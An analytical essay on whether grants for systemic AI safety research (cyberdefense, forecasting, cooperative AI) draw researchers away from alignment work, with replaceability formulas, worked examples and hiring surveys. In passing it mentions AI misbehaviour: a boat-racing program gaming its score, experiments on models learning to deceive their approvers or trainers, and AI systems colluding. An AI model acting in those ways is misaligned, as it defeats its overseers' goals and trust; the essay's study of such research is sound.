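# Talent substitutability between systemic AI safety research and alignment research

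## Systemic safety, alignment, and why their talent pools matter

Alignment research and systemic safety research are two branches of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Alignment researchers work on the AI systems themselves, trying to make them pursue the goals and follow the values that people intend. Systemic safety researchers use machine learning (methods by which software learns from data) to make the setting in which AI operates safer, mainly by improving cyberdefense, forecasting, decision-making, and cooperation.

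Systemic safety and alignment research both employ people who can train and test machine-learning models. Funding a systemic project may therefore draw researchers away from alignment, in which case the alignment work they would have done is lost. It may also draw nobody away, because the people on the project would never have worked on alignment. Funders who care about both kinds of research need to know which is closer to the truth before deciding how much systemic work to fund.

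### The four parts of machine learning safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides machine learning safety into four problems. Robustness research makes models that withstand attackers and rare events. Monitoring research helps people see what a model is doing, including whether someone is misusing it or it has functions its makers did not expect. Alignment research builds models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety research, which the paper also calls "external safety", uses machine learning to address dangers in an AI system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

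A formula from the study of industrial accidents shows how the parts fit together. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write it as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. A driver reduces the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by choosing safer roads and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. In AI, robustness research lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard that comes from the model itself. Systemic safety can lower all three, but it does so from outside the model.

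Alignment is hard partly because designers usually have to give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. An alignment project on this problem would start with a neural network that scores outcomes by how well they match human values. The researchers would have a second system maximize that score, look for bad outcomes that score well, and repair the scoring network so that such outcomes no longer do.

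The paper develops two areas of systemic safety. One is cybersecurity, which matters because AI systems run on ordinary software that attackers can break into, and because AI may make attacks cheaper. One proposed project is a model that predicts the next phase of a cyberattack during the attack. Its developers would judge it by how early its warnings come, how many are correct, how many attacks it misses and how well it explains its predictions.

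The other area is the judgment of the people and institutions that direct powerful AI. A researcher in this area could train a model to estimate the probability of political or epidemiological events some months ahead. The researcher could then test whether the model predicts a major historical event using only information from before it happened.

Cooperation gets only a passing mention in 2021, as something that "may emerge as a research area". A year later, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, made it a third systemic area under the name cooperative AI. They suggest, for example, a reputation system for AI agents (programs that act on their own), so that an agent could check another's past behavior before dealing with it. *Cooperative AI*, a beginner's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the field as related to alignment but distinct from it, with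 a focus on a world with many powerful systems and many people whose values differ.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that safety needs all four kinds of research, and compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. For example, a well-aligned model is still dangerous if an intruder controls the computer it runs on. This is a good reason not to drop any of the four entirely, but it doesn't help a funder decide where the next researcher should go.

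### How the systemic areas compare with alignment

Woodside and Hendrycks gave each problem one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika collected the same ratings in one table and called them rough estimates. They define importance as the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, neglectedness as how little research the problem has received, and tractability as how much progress extra resources would probably bring.

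| Problem | Branch | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Aversion to power | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Clarifying human values | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cyberdefense | Systemic | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Forecasting and decisions | Systemic | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | Systemic | 3 | 3 | 1 |

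Cyberdefense loses a point for importance because reckless groups that fail to steal a powerful system may still build one. It gets the highest tractability score because it applies machine learning and may not need new fundamental research. Woodside and Hendrycks also list criticisms of each area, not all of which they endorse. Critics of cyberdefense say that funders should explore before making large commitments, that the money could improve attacks, and that security helps little if an AI system is about as dangerous in good hands as in bad ones.

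Forecasting received two points for importance because better forecasting would not by itself solve any fundamental problem in AI safety. The task was also well beyond the models of 2022. Some critics think prediction is so similar to intelligence that progress on it would make AI more capable in general. Others use the writer Nassim Taleb's argument that people who rely on forecasts become more exposed to rare disasters. Testing how well a model predicts rare events is also difficult because it requires decades of historical data.

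Cooperative AI is limited mainly by tractability. In 2022 it was especially hard to do meaningful research on several agents making long series of decisions. Critics add that methods that help AI systems cooperate might also help them collude, and that failures spread faster among closely connected systems. One reader of the post doubted the top score for neglectedness, citing a count of nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 alone on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

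The same score looks outdated for cyberdefense. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a survey by Chaver, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, finds that defense against AI-driven cyberattacks now has more mainstream attention and resources than any other part of AI security.

Neglectedness scores have another weakness as a guide to talent. Hendrycks and Mazeika count a problem as more likely to be neglected when it lies outside most researchers' skills. All seven problems in the table score a three for neglectedness, which can mean either that many people could do the work but few have tried, or that few people could do it. A funder worried about taking researchers from alignment would want to treat those situations very differently.

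### The broader British use of "systemic"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of AI, uses the same phrase more broadly. In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the phrase covers the risks to society from the deployment of AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. Systemic safety in this sense includes studying what happens when hospitals, schools and banks come to depend on AI, whether or not the research uses machine learning. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) contrasts it with "model safety", which is broader than alignment because it includes tests for harmful capabilities.

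The two meanings overlap. AISI's meaning includes the defensive use of advanced AI to protect critical infrastructure, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call cyberdefense, and the study of how AI agents interact. But most of the work AISI has funded falls outside this overlap. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that won grants of up to £200,000 each, out of more than 300 applications. They include studies of AI in judicial decisions, privacy and smart wearable devices, and the oversight of language models in clinics. One project, at King's College London, evaluates how groups of AI agents cooperate. Another part of the portfolio aims at AI systems that make "safer and more aligned choices", which is close to alignment research.

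An expert on clinical software or workplace safety who applies to AISI probably would not have done alignment research otherwise. An estimate of shared talent from grant lists would therefore be far too high if it counted all 300 applications as losses to alignment. But these experts' poor fit for an alignment team is little evidence about whether people who train forecasting models would fit one.

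### Two researchers and what a grant changes

A machine-learning researcher might have two job offers for the coming year. One team wants her to train a model that forecasts wars and epidemics. The other wants her to run alignment experiments, such as testing whether a model that learns from human approval also learns to deceive the people who approve. In either job, she would spend much of her day preparing data, training models, designing tests and investigating odd results. If a foundation funds the forecasting team and she joins it, the alignment team loses a year of her work.

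Another example is a software-security specialist who has spent ten years tracing break-ins on company networks. He joins a grant-funded project to build an AI intrusion detector. Without the grant he would have kept working for a security company, and he has never considered alignment research or been offered a chance to do it. His move takes an employee from the security company but no researcher from alignment, although the foundation could have given the same money to an alignment team.

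Systemic safety and alignment research draw on different talent pools. A *talent pool* consists of the people who could do a given kind of job with realistic training and would take it at a realistic salary. A gifted programmer who would not take an alignment job because the research seems dull is outside the alignment pool, and so is an enthusiast who could not do the work even after any training an employer would pay for.

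*Substitutability* is the degree to which the same person can do either kind of research, allowing for output lost in switching. It can differ by direction. For example, an alignment researcher might learn to build forecasting models faster than a forecaster learns to do alignment research. The *opportunity cost* of a systemic grant is the alignment work that a funder gives up when money or people go to a systemic project. Only substitutability into alignment affects this cost, which depends on how likely the project's researchers were to do alignment work otherwise and how much they would have achieved there.

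### One pool, separate pools, or a pool that differs by role

If systemic safety and alignment research draw on the same talent pool, anyone hired for systemic work could have worked on alignment instead. A funder should then approve a systemic project only if it looks better than the alignment work the same people would do. The funder should also seriously consider grants that train newcomers, since these enlarge the pool for both fields.

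A dispute over forecasting involves a similar view, though it is mainly about money. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years, much of it part-time, on forecasting. One commenter replied that the work of the Forecasting Research Institute, a leading organization in the field, should compete against all AI safety budgets and meet a much higher standard. The institute's chief executive agreed that comparing it with other AI-related funding was broadly right. Neither the post nor the replies show that the forecasters would otherwise have done alignment research, and the hours hobbyists spend on prediction websites are poor evidence that they would have.

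If the talent pools are separate, a funder need not worry about drawing researchers away from alignment and can consider only whether the systemic project is worth its money. Chaver's survey provides some evidence of separate pools for security work. It excludes projects that rely on heavy machine-learning research, such as alignment training, though Chaver acknowledges that the areas overlap. The people it finds in short supply include mid-career security engineers and specialists in AI infrastructure, but Chaver does not claim that they could not do alignment research.

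Woodside and Hendrycks write that many of their research directions suit the broader machine-learning community, not just the small group whose sole motive is to prevent an existential catastrophe. This seems to support the same conclusion, because a systemic project that recruits from the broader community takes nobody from the small group. However, their list also includes alignment problems. If outsiders are willing to work on those too, a systemic grant may still draw away some people whom alignment could have recruited. That depends on whether the newcomers care about the particular topic or would accept paid work on any interesting problem.

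The talent pool may also depend more on the role than on the field. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* gives two examples of work on AI and human judgment. One is running experiments on which arguments help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. Forethought considers this strongly related to scalable oversight, the part of alignment research that deals with supervising AI on tasks people cannot easily judge. The other is using AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. Someone who designs the experiments is a more obvious candidate for an alignment job than someone who maintains the supply of forecasting questions.

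The same can happen within a single project. Suppose a cyberdefense grant pays for three security engineers and one machine-learning researcher. On the one-pool view, all four are potential losses to alignment, and on the separate-pools view, none are. If the pool differs by role, only the machine-learning researcher is likely to be a potential loss, and the funder would learn more from the applicants' CVs than from the proposal's title.

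## How to calculate what a systemic grant costs alignment

Systemic safety and alignment research could be substitutes in two senses. One person might be able to do either job, or a result in one field might make a result in the other unnecessary. Either can be true without the other. A machine-learning researcher may be equally good at building intrusion detectors and at testing models for deception, but a perfect intrusion detector would not stop a model from deceiving its users. Conversely, a security engineer who keeps thieves from copying a powerful model and an alignment researcher who trains it to refuse to plan attacks both make the same attack less likely, although neither could do the other's job.

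A systemic grant displaces alignment work only to the extent that the same people could do either kind of work. Whether the results of one can substitute for the results of the other matters only later, when a funder weighs the lost alignment work against what the systemic project would achieve.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the grant

The cost to alignment is the difference between the alignment research that happens if the funder makes the systemic grant and the alignment research that happens if the funder does something else. Writers on career choice call this kind of comparison *replaceability*. 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on doing good through their careers, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). If she had turned the job down, another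 surgeon would probably have taken it, so her taking the job saved fewer than 100 additional lives.

In 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety commissioned models that apply the same comparison to programs for AI safety researchers. The models count research in quality-adjusted years, weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. A program's benefit is the expected total with the program minus the expected total without it. One program was a contest to detect trojans, harmful functions hidden in a model. The Center guessed that half of the scientists who entered would have worked on such problems anyway. On a scale where research on adversarial robustness has a relevance of 1, it estimated that the contest raised the average relevance of their later work from 5.05 to 5.15. The contest's lasting effect is therefore the extra 0.10, about a fiftieth of the 5.15 it would get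 if all the relevance of that work were credited to it.

The same models also include a $500,000 grant that pays a talented scientist to study trojans for a year. The modelers assumed that the scientist would otherwise have done work irrelevant to safety. That may be reasonable for some people, but a funder who assumed it about everyone on a systemic project would leave out any alignment research those people would otherwise have done.

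### The formula

Suppose a grant of G dollars would employ N researchers on a systemic project for one year. The funder could instead give the money to alignment organizations, where a *researcher-year* (one person working full time for a year) costs C dollars, including computing and overheads. The money would pay for G/C researcher-years.

The organizations also need people to hire. Let H be the number of suitable candidates who are available to alignment but not yet working in it, and for whom supervision exists. Turning down the systemic project may add to their number. The *diversion share*, p, is the fraction of the project's researchers who would do alignment research if the funder turned the project down, so the project would release Np people. Alignment organizations can hire no more people than they can pay and no more than they can find, which means that moving the money buys

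the smaller of G/C and H + Np

researcher-years.

These years are not all equally productive. The *marginal hire* is the last person an alignment organization would take on at present, and this person's yearly output serves as the unit, 1. The *relative output*, q, is what a researcher who changes field produces in alignment compared with the marginal hire. The H candidates count at 1 each and people from the systemic project count at q. If q is below 1, a well-informed employer hires the waiting candidates first, and the cost to alignment is

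min(G/C, H) + q × min(Np, G/C − H),

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities and the second term is zero if H is at least G/C.

The rule of taking the smaller quantity comes from labor economics. In many models, wages adjust until the number of workers employers want equals the number who want jobs. Other models let wages adjust slowly, in which case employment equals the smaller of those two numbers. Quandt and Rosen (1985), in *Unemployment, Disequilibrium, and the Short Run Phillips Curve*, used this rule for the whole American labor market and called it a reasonable approximation. They noted that it hides differences within the market, since some parts may be short of workers while others have too many. Alignment could easily have a surplus of junior applicants and a shortage of experienced ones.

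Such a mismatch can easily arise in a small, specialized field. *Improving Estimation of Labor Market Disequilibrium through Inclusion of Shortage Indicators* applies a model of this type to American anesthesiologists and adds survey answers about shortages, which improved the model's fit and its predictions. Surveys of alignment employers could likewise help a funder decide whether G/C or H + Np is smaller.

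### A $1 million example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A funder is considering a $1 million systemic project with four researchers. An alignment researcher-year costs $250,000, so $1 million would pay for four alignment researcher-years. The systemic researchers would each produce 80% as much as the marginal alignment hire if they worked on alignment.

| Waiting candidates (H) | Diversion share (p) | People available (H + Np) | Alignment hires | Cost to alignment |
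|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 waiting candidates | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 4 waiting candidates | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 waiting candidate | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 waiting candidate, 1 from the project | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 waiting candidate, 3 from the project | 3.4 |

With ten candidates waiting, money is the *binding constraint*, the resource whose shortage limits alignment work. The grant reduces alignment output by four units even if everyone on the systemic project is like the software-security specialist in the earlier example, who had never considered an alignment job.

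With one candidate waiting, people are scarcer than money, and the cost depends heavily on the diversion share, p. It rises from 1 to 3.4 as p goes from 0 to 0.75, then stops rising because the money has run out. The range narrows with each additional candidate: it is 2 to 3.6 with two waiting and 3 to 3.8 with three, and with four or more the cost is 4 regardless of p. Overlap between the talent pools therefore matters most when alignment is short of people, and a funder who is confident that many good candidates are waiting for money has little reason to investigate p.

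This last conclusion holds only if q is at most 1. If the systemic researchers were better than the marginal hire, alignment organizations would want them first. With q at 1.2 and p at 1, the cost would be 4.8 even with ten candidates waiting.

When people are scarce, some of the money is left over. In the row with a cost of 1, the alignment organization spends $250,000 and has nobody to hire with the other $750,000. The formula gives this money no value, but the funder could spend it on training new researchers or save it for a later year. The formula also treats all ten waiting candidates as equally good, although those further down an employer's list would probably be weaker.

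### Counting the same person twice

Counting both the $1 million and the four researchers overstates alignment's loss, because the researchers would need salaries in alignment too, and the $1 million could pay either them or four other people. Adding the four researcher-years the money would have paid for to the 3.2 the researchers would have produced gives 7.2, nearly twice the largest figure in the table.

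The figure of 7.2 is right only if alignment employers have four suitable candidates they can't afford to hire and also enough spare money to hire the four people from the project. Employers with that much spare money would already have hired the candidates. If employers instead have unspent funds and nobody suitable to hire, the project's money would make no difference to them, and alignment loses only the output of the people the project takes, Npq, which is 3.2 if all four would have moved.

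### Why more money may not buy more researchers

The formula holds C fixed. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explains why this can go wrong. If people are the only input, research spending equals the number of researchers times their average wage. When the number of researchers cannot grow, extra spending can only raise wages. One employer can still expand, but only by hiring from others. H therefore has to exclude people who already work in alignment, because an alignment organization that uses the $1 million to hire four researchers from another adds no one to the field.

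In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found evidence of the effect in American wage data. He concluded that a significant part of government research spending went into higher pay, and that the usual estimates of its effectiveness might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Romer reports his finding that federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of national income between 1980 and 1984, which raised physicists' wages by an estimated 6.2 percent. If alignment salaries and other costs rose by the same percentage, $1 million would pay for about 3.8 researcher-years instead of four. Other alignment employers would also have to pay higher salaries, so they could hire fewer people. A single $1 million grant would hardly change salaries, but the effect could matter to a funder dividing $100 million.

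Romer separates this problem from "additionality", which is whether a grant increases total spending or replaces money that would have come from elsewhere. He cites Scott Wallsten's work on a US grant program for small businesses, where grants seemed to replace other funds with little or no net increase in research. Suppose that, similarly, half of any new alignment grant only replaces money from other donors, who then spend it outside the field. With ten candidates waiting, $1 million would add two researcher-years, and alignment would lose two instead of four to the systemic project. If another donor would fund the systemic project after a refusal, its researchers would stay where they are and p would be zero, however well suited they are to alignment.

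### When supervisors are the limit

An alignment organization may have money and plenty of applicants but no one with time to supervise them. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, based *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* on 23 interviews it conducted in late 2025. It reports that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so employers look for people who need little supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, also describes a good supply of young researchers and a shortage of seniors to guide them.

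In that case H is zero even though many people are applying, because H counts only candidates for whom supervision exists. Junior researchers released by a systemic project would join the other applicants without adding any alignment work. A senior researcher could add some because she can create positions for others.

Suppose the four-person systemic team consists of one senior and three juniors, and exactly one of them would move to alignment, so p is 0.25. If a junior moves, alignment gains nothing. If the senior moves and can supervise three juniors, alignment gains her, counted at 0.8, and three juniors from the queue, counted at 1 each, for a total of 3.8. Applying the formula to the team's average would give 0.8 in both cases. A funder who suspects that supervision is the limit should therefore estimate p separately for senior staff.

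The figure of 3.8 is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the senior researcher could supervise alignment projects as soon as she arrives, without losing time for her own research. The people MATS Research interviewed highly valued "research taste", the ability to choose and scope promising projects without constant guidance. Someone who has it in forecasting may need time to develop it in alignment.

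### If the money leaves the field

The calculation so far assumes that the funder is choosing between systemic safety and alignment. But a foundation that turns down a cyberdefense project might give the money to malaria prevention instead. In that case, the systemic grant takes no money from alignment, and its effect on alignment depends only on what its researchers would have done without it.

If alignment employers have a fixed number of posts and have filled them all, a newcomer can get in only by displacing another applicant. That applicant is the marginal hire, whose output is 1, so alignment gains q − 1. If q is 1.3, the gain is 0.3. If q is 0.8, the gain would be −0.2, but an employer who judged the newcomer correctly would not hire them, and nothing would change. Funding the systemic project in these conditions therefore takes very little away from alignment.

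A displaced applicant may take another alignment job and displace someone there. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticized the simple comparison between a worker and a replacement for ignoring this chain. If the number of alignment posts is fixed, the chain ends when someone leaves for, or stays in, other work, and the outcome may depend on what that person values. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that anyone who takes a post that a similar person would have filled may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people displaced. For example, a newcomer to alignment could end up adding a researcher to forecasting if the person at the end of the chain prefers that field.

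Posts are rarely completely fixed. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many jobs come into being when one more person enters a field, and uses supply and demand to get an answer between zero and one. An extra job seeker pushes wages down slightly. This leads employers to create some posts and leads some other workers to leave. If e_d measures how strongly employers respond to wages and e_s how strongly workers do, the number of new jobs is

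r = e_d / (e_s + e_d).

If both respond equally, one entrant creates half a job. An entrant creates almost no jobs where a rule fixes the number of places, as with training posts for British barristers. An entrant creates almost one job where an employer struggles to find suitable people and hires everyone above a certain standard, which Kuhn calls "threshold hiring" in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

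This model treats all workers as equally skilled. If a newcomer to alignment instead produces q times as much as a marginal hire and displaces a fraction 1 − r of one, the newcomer adds q − (1 − r). With q at 0.8, the gain is 0.3 if r is 0.5 and 0.8 if r is 1. A systemic project that keeps four such people out of alignment would then reduce alignment output by the work of 1.2 or 3.2 marginal hires, respectively.

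The value of r can also depend on seniority. According to 80,000 Hours, one more British medical student adds no doctors, because students compete for a set number of places. A qualified doctor who enters or stays in the profession adds roughly half a job, because employers have more freedom to hire. An alignment training program with 50 places may resemble a medical school, even if the organizations that hire its graduates do not.

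American mathematics saw a case of displacement after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many accomplished Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, where they competed for what NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* calls a "relatively fixed number of research jobs". *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) found that, compared with Americans who worked on other topics, those who worked on topics popular in the Soviet Union published less, moved more often to lower-ranked institutions, and in many cases stopped publishing early. The newcomers' own papers made up for the loss but did not raise the total output of American mathematics.

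*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) provides experimental evidence from ordinary jobs. The experiment randomly varied the share of young, educated job seekers who received help finding work in 235 French labor markets. Those who received help were more likely to have a stable job eight months later, but partly at the expense of those who did not, and this displacement was worse where jobs were scarce. Both studies suggest that a funder should assume a low r when alignment employers have no money for new posts, but they provide little evidence about employers with money and unfilled vacancies.

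Replaceability can also lead people to dismiss real losses. In its 2015 post, 80,000 Hours apologized for sometimes presenting the idea too simply, which may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs. It said a worker may be hard to replace because the employer may find no one else at the same salary, or because the top candidate may be much better than the next. It recommended asking employers what they would do if they could not make the hire. A funder can ask alignment organizations the same question about the people on a systemic team.

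### Researchers who reach alignment through systemic work

A systemic grant may also bring someone into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed in industry, and she may later switch to alignment. Her alignment work then offsets alignment work lost because of the grant.

Suppose one of the four researchers in the $1 million example joins alignment when the year ends, stays for three years and produces 0.8 a year, or 2.4 in all. Later research may be worth less than research now. At the Center for AI Safety's discount of 20 percent a year, which it notes is not a consensus view, her three years are worth about 1.6. If one candidate is waiting and p is zero, alignment loses 1 at the start because of the grant but ends up about 0.6 ahead.

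The result holds only if alignment is still short of people when she arrives and she would not have gone into it without the grant. If alignment is short of money instead and ten candidates are waiting, she either fails to get a post or displaces someone, so there is almost nothing to subtract. If she would have gone into alignment directly, she is already counted in p, and the grant only delayed her arrival.

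One in four is also an optimistic guess. The Center for AI Safety assumed that 2 percent of the scientists' later research would shift toward the topic of its trojan-detection contest. If the same share of the four researchers' later work shifted to alignment, the discounted gain over three years would be about 0.1. A year in a full-time research job probably changes more careers than a contest does, so the true figure could well be higher.

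## What alignment employers are short of

How much a systemic grant reduces alignment research depends on how many suitable people are waiting for alignment jobs (H), and on whether the field is limited mainly by money, people or supervision. Alignment organizations don't publish this information, so funders have to infer it from employer surveys and counts of job advertisements.

Each constraint should show up differently in employers' answers. An employer short of money turns away applicants it would like to hire. An employer short of people has money for a post but cannot fill it. An employer short of supervisors has money but still rejects applicants who could do good work with some guidance. A stated need for "more researchers" fits all three cases, so the most useful answers concern posts left open, money left unspent and good applicants turned down.

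### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and policy experts to decide what kinds of people its training program should produce. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues use the answers to describe three types of researcher. *Iterators* run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda and use the result of each experiment to choose the next one. *Connectors* create agendas, using theory to decide which experiments are worth running. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects, or by communicating.

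In a project on models that deceive their trainers, for example, a Connector might propose a new explanation of why deception arises. An Iterator would test the explanation on a dozen models. An Amplifier would recruit the team, keep it on schedule and explain its results to others.

Safety teams at large AI companies, which had a backlog of experiments to run, most wanted Iterators. So did organizations with fewer than ten staff, most of which were founded by a single Connector to pursue their own idea. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Hardly anyone wanted more Connectors, although many applicants to training programs hoped to become one.

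The constraints varied across the interviews. The smallest organizations were generally short of money. Funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on a few promising agendas.

yams and colleagues also consider where each type could come from, which bears directly on substitutability. They think it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside AI safety, because people learn to reason about the subject mainly by spending a lot of time on it. Iterators from outside can need six months or more of extra training. Amplifiers are in good supply elsewhere, and organizations often succeed with ones who have little experience of AI safety. A systemic researcher who trains and tests models most resembles an Iterator, so six months is a reasonable first guess at the training needed. The guess could be too high for someone who already follows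 AI safety closely.

These results describe the past market rather than the present one. MATS published what it called a distilled consensus, without counts, so readers cannot tell whether 25 of the 31 people wanted Iterators or only ten.

### A shortage of supervisors and a queue of juniors

By the end of 2025, a shortage of supervisors had become the most common complaint, even at organizations with funding. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, who spoke mostly about technical work. MATS again reported impressions rather than counts.

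The shortage makes employers very selective. If a senior researcher can guide three people well, a poor choice wastes a third of that capacity and may take extra time to correct. To find people who can work almost alone from the start, employers rely on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. MATS found that employers give such evidence more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Juniors who never get a first job don't become seniors, so the shortage tends to sustain itself.

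This way of hiring would also disadvantage people from systemic projects. A forecasting researcher with excellent papers may have no referee whom an alignment employer trusts, and could lose the job to a weaker candidate who has one. An estimate of p based only on skills would then be too high. Jobs building safety measures into AI companies' products are even harder to get, because the companies separate this work from safety research and largely give it to engineers they already employ. A few large organizations told MATS that internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring even though they had room to grow.

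MATS stands to benefit from some of these findings. It runs a fellowship, and it reports that fellowships are crucial to hiring because they let employers observe candidates for longer. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and its report ends with an appeal for donations. The finding that supervisors are scarce is somewhat more credible because it is less convenient for an organization that trains juniors.

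Meanwhile, the number of juniors is growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Only some of these graduates will want alignment jobs or be ready for them, so the figure is an upper limit on new candidates from fellowships, not an estimate of H.

AI safety organizations publicly advertise few entry-level jobs. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 openings in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. It classed 6 percent, or about four, as accessible to people early in their careers, because the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow" or the description asked for at most two years' experience. Another 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 roles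 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four.

Comparing the four jobs with the 2,000 graduates would be misleading, because the count covers eight organizations on one day, and employers who hire through recommendations often don't advertise. The count is good evidence that juniors will find few advertised openings. It is weaker evidence that a lack of supervisors is the reason, because the senior titles also include directors and chiefs of staff, many of whom do no research.

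*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. An experienced leader of a systemic project, such as the head of a cyberdefense laboratory, may know too little about alignment to set a research agenda, but could perhaps manage a team for someone who can. If so, alignment research could lose more by not having that leader than by not having a brilliant forecaster who works alone.

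### What employers ask for

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organizations that work on making advanced AI go well. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the people these leaders found hardest to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The list does not include any type of technical researcher.

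Alignment teams may still have been short of researchers. The respondents ran organizations of several kinds, and a policy institute's need for Mandarin speakers is not evidence of what an alignment laboratory needs. Barnes gives no separate results for technical employers. Several respondents said that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a short course or fellowship to be hired. They excluded technical AI research, which is the case that matters for a systemic researcher who wants to move into alignment. The survey's tone is generally encouraging, but it comes from an organization that advertises jobs and wants people to apply for them.

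The 80,000 Hours job board provides a larger but cruder dataset. Between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026, it carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with one or more of the main skills required. Research was the most common tag, on 43 percent of postings, followed by policy (24 percent), software engineering (21 percent), operations (19 percent), information security (19 percent) and management (14 percent). The operations figure is too high because the tag also covered strategy jobs before mid-2024.

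| Postings | Number | Tagged research | Tagged research and software engineering | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | 43% | 10% | Research |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 17% | Information security (49%) |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 16% | Policy (55%) |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 10% | Research |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 10% | Research |

Not every employer fits into one of the four groups, and a few employers dominate two of them. Anthropic posted 253 of the AI companies' jobs, and the UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of the public institutions' jobs.

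The research tag overstates the demand for alignment researchers because it includes research on law and policy. More postings combined research with policy (414) than with software engineering (362). The combination of research and software engineering is the closest match to a job running machine-learning experiments. It averaged about 120 postings a year over three years across the whole field, including many with no connection to alignment.

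Only 148 postings combined research with management, which seems low if supervisors are as scarce as MATS reports. One explanation is that employers fill senior jobs through people they know. The board's 349 leadership postings rarely called for researchers, with 9 percent tagged as research and 52 percent as management. The counts are also rough, since one posting can cover several jobs and an employer may advertise the same job twice.

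### More money, but few people to give it away

The supply of money has changed quickly. *Building the field of AI safety*, an EA Forum index of posts, lists one from August 2023 titled *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. The most recent figures suggest that this is no longer true of the field as a whole. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, estimates how much each of 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

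| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | 11 |

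The total rises from about $570 million to about $1.85 billion. Both sums are approximate because many of the figures are guesses from public information and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially uncertain because it had not published a list of its AI grants by November. But the total is clearly rising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, and it recommended $63 million.

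Not all of this money could go to alignment. Macroscopic's priorities in AI are misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation supports work on cyberdefense and biological threats as well as model safety. A grant from money already reserved for cyberdefense doesn't reduce the funding available for alignment.

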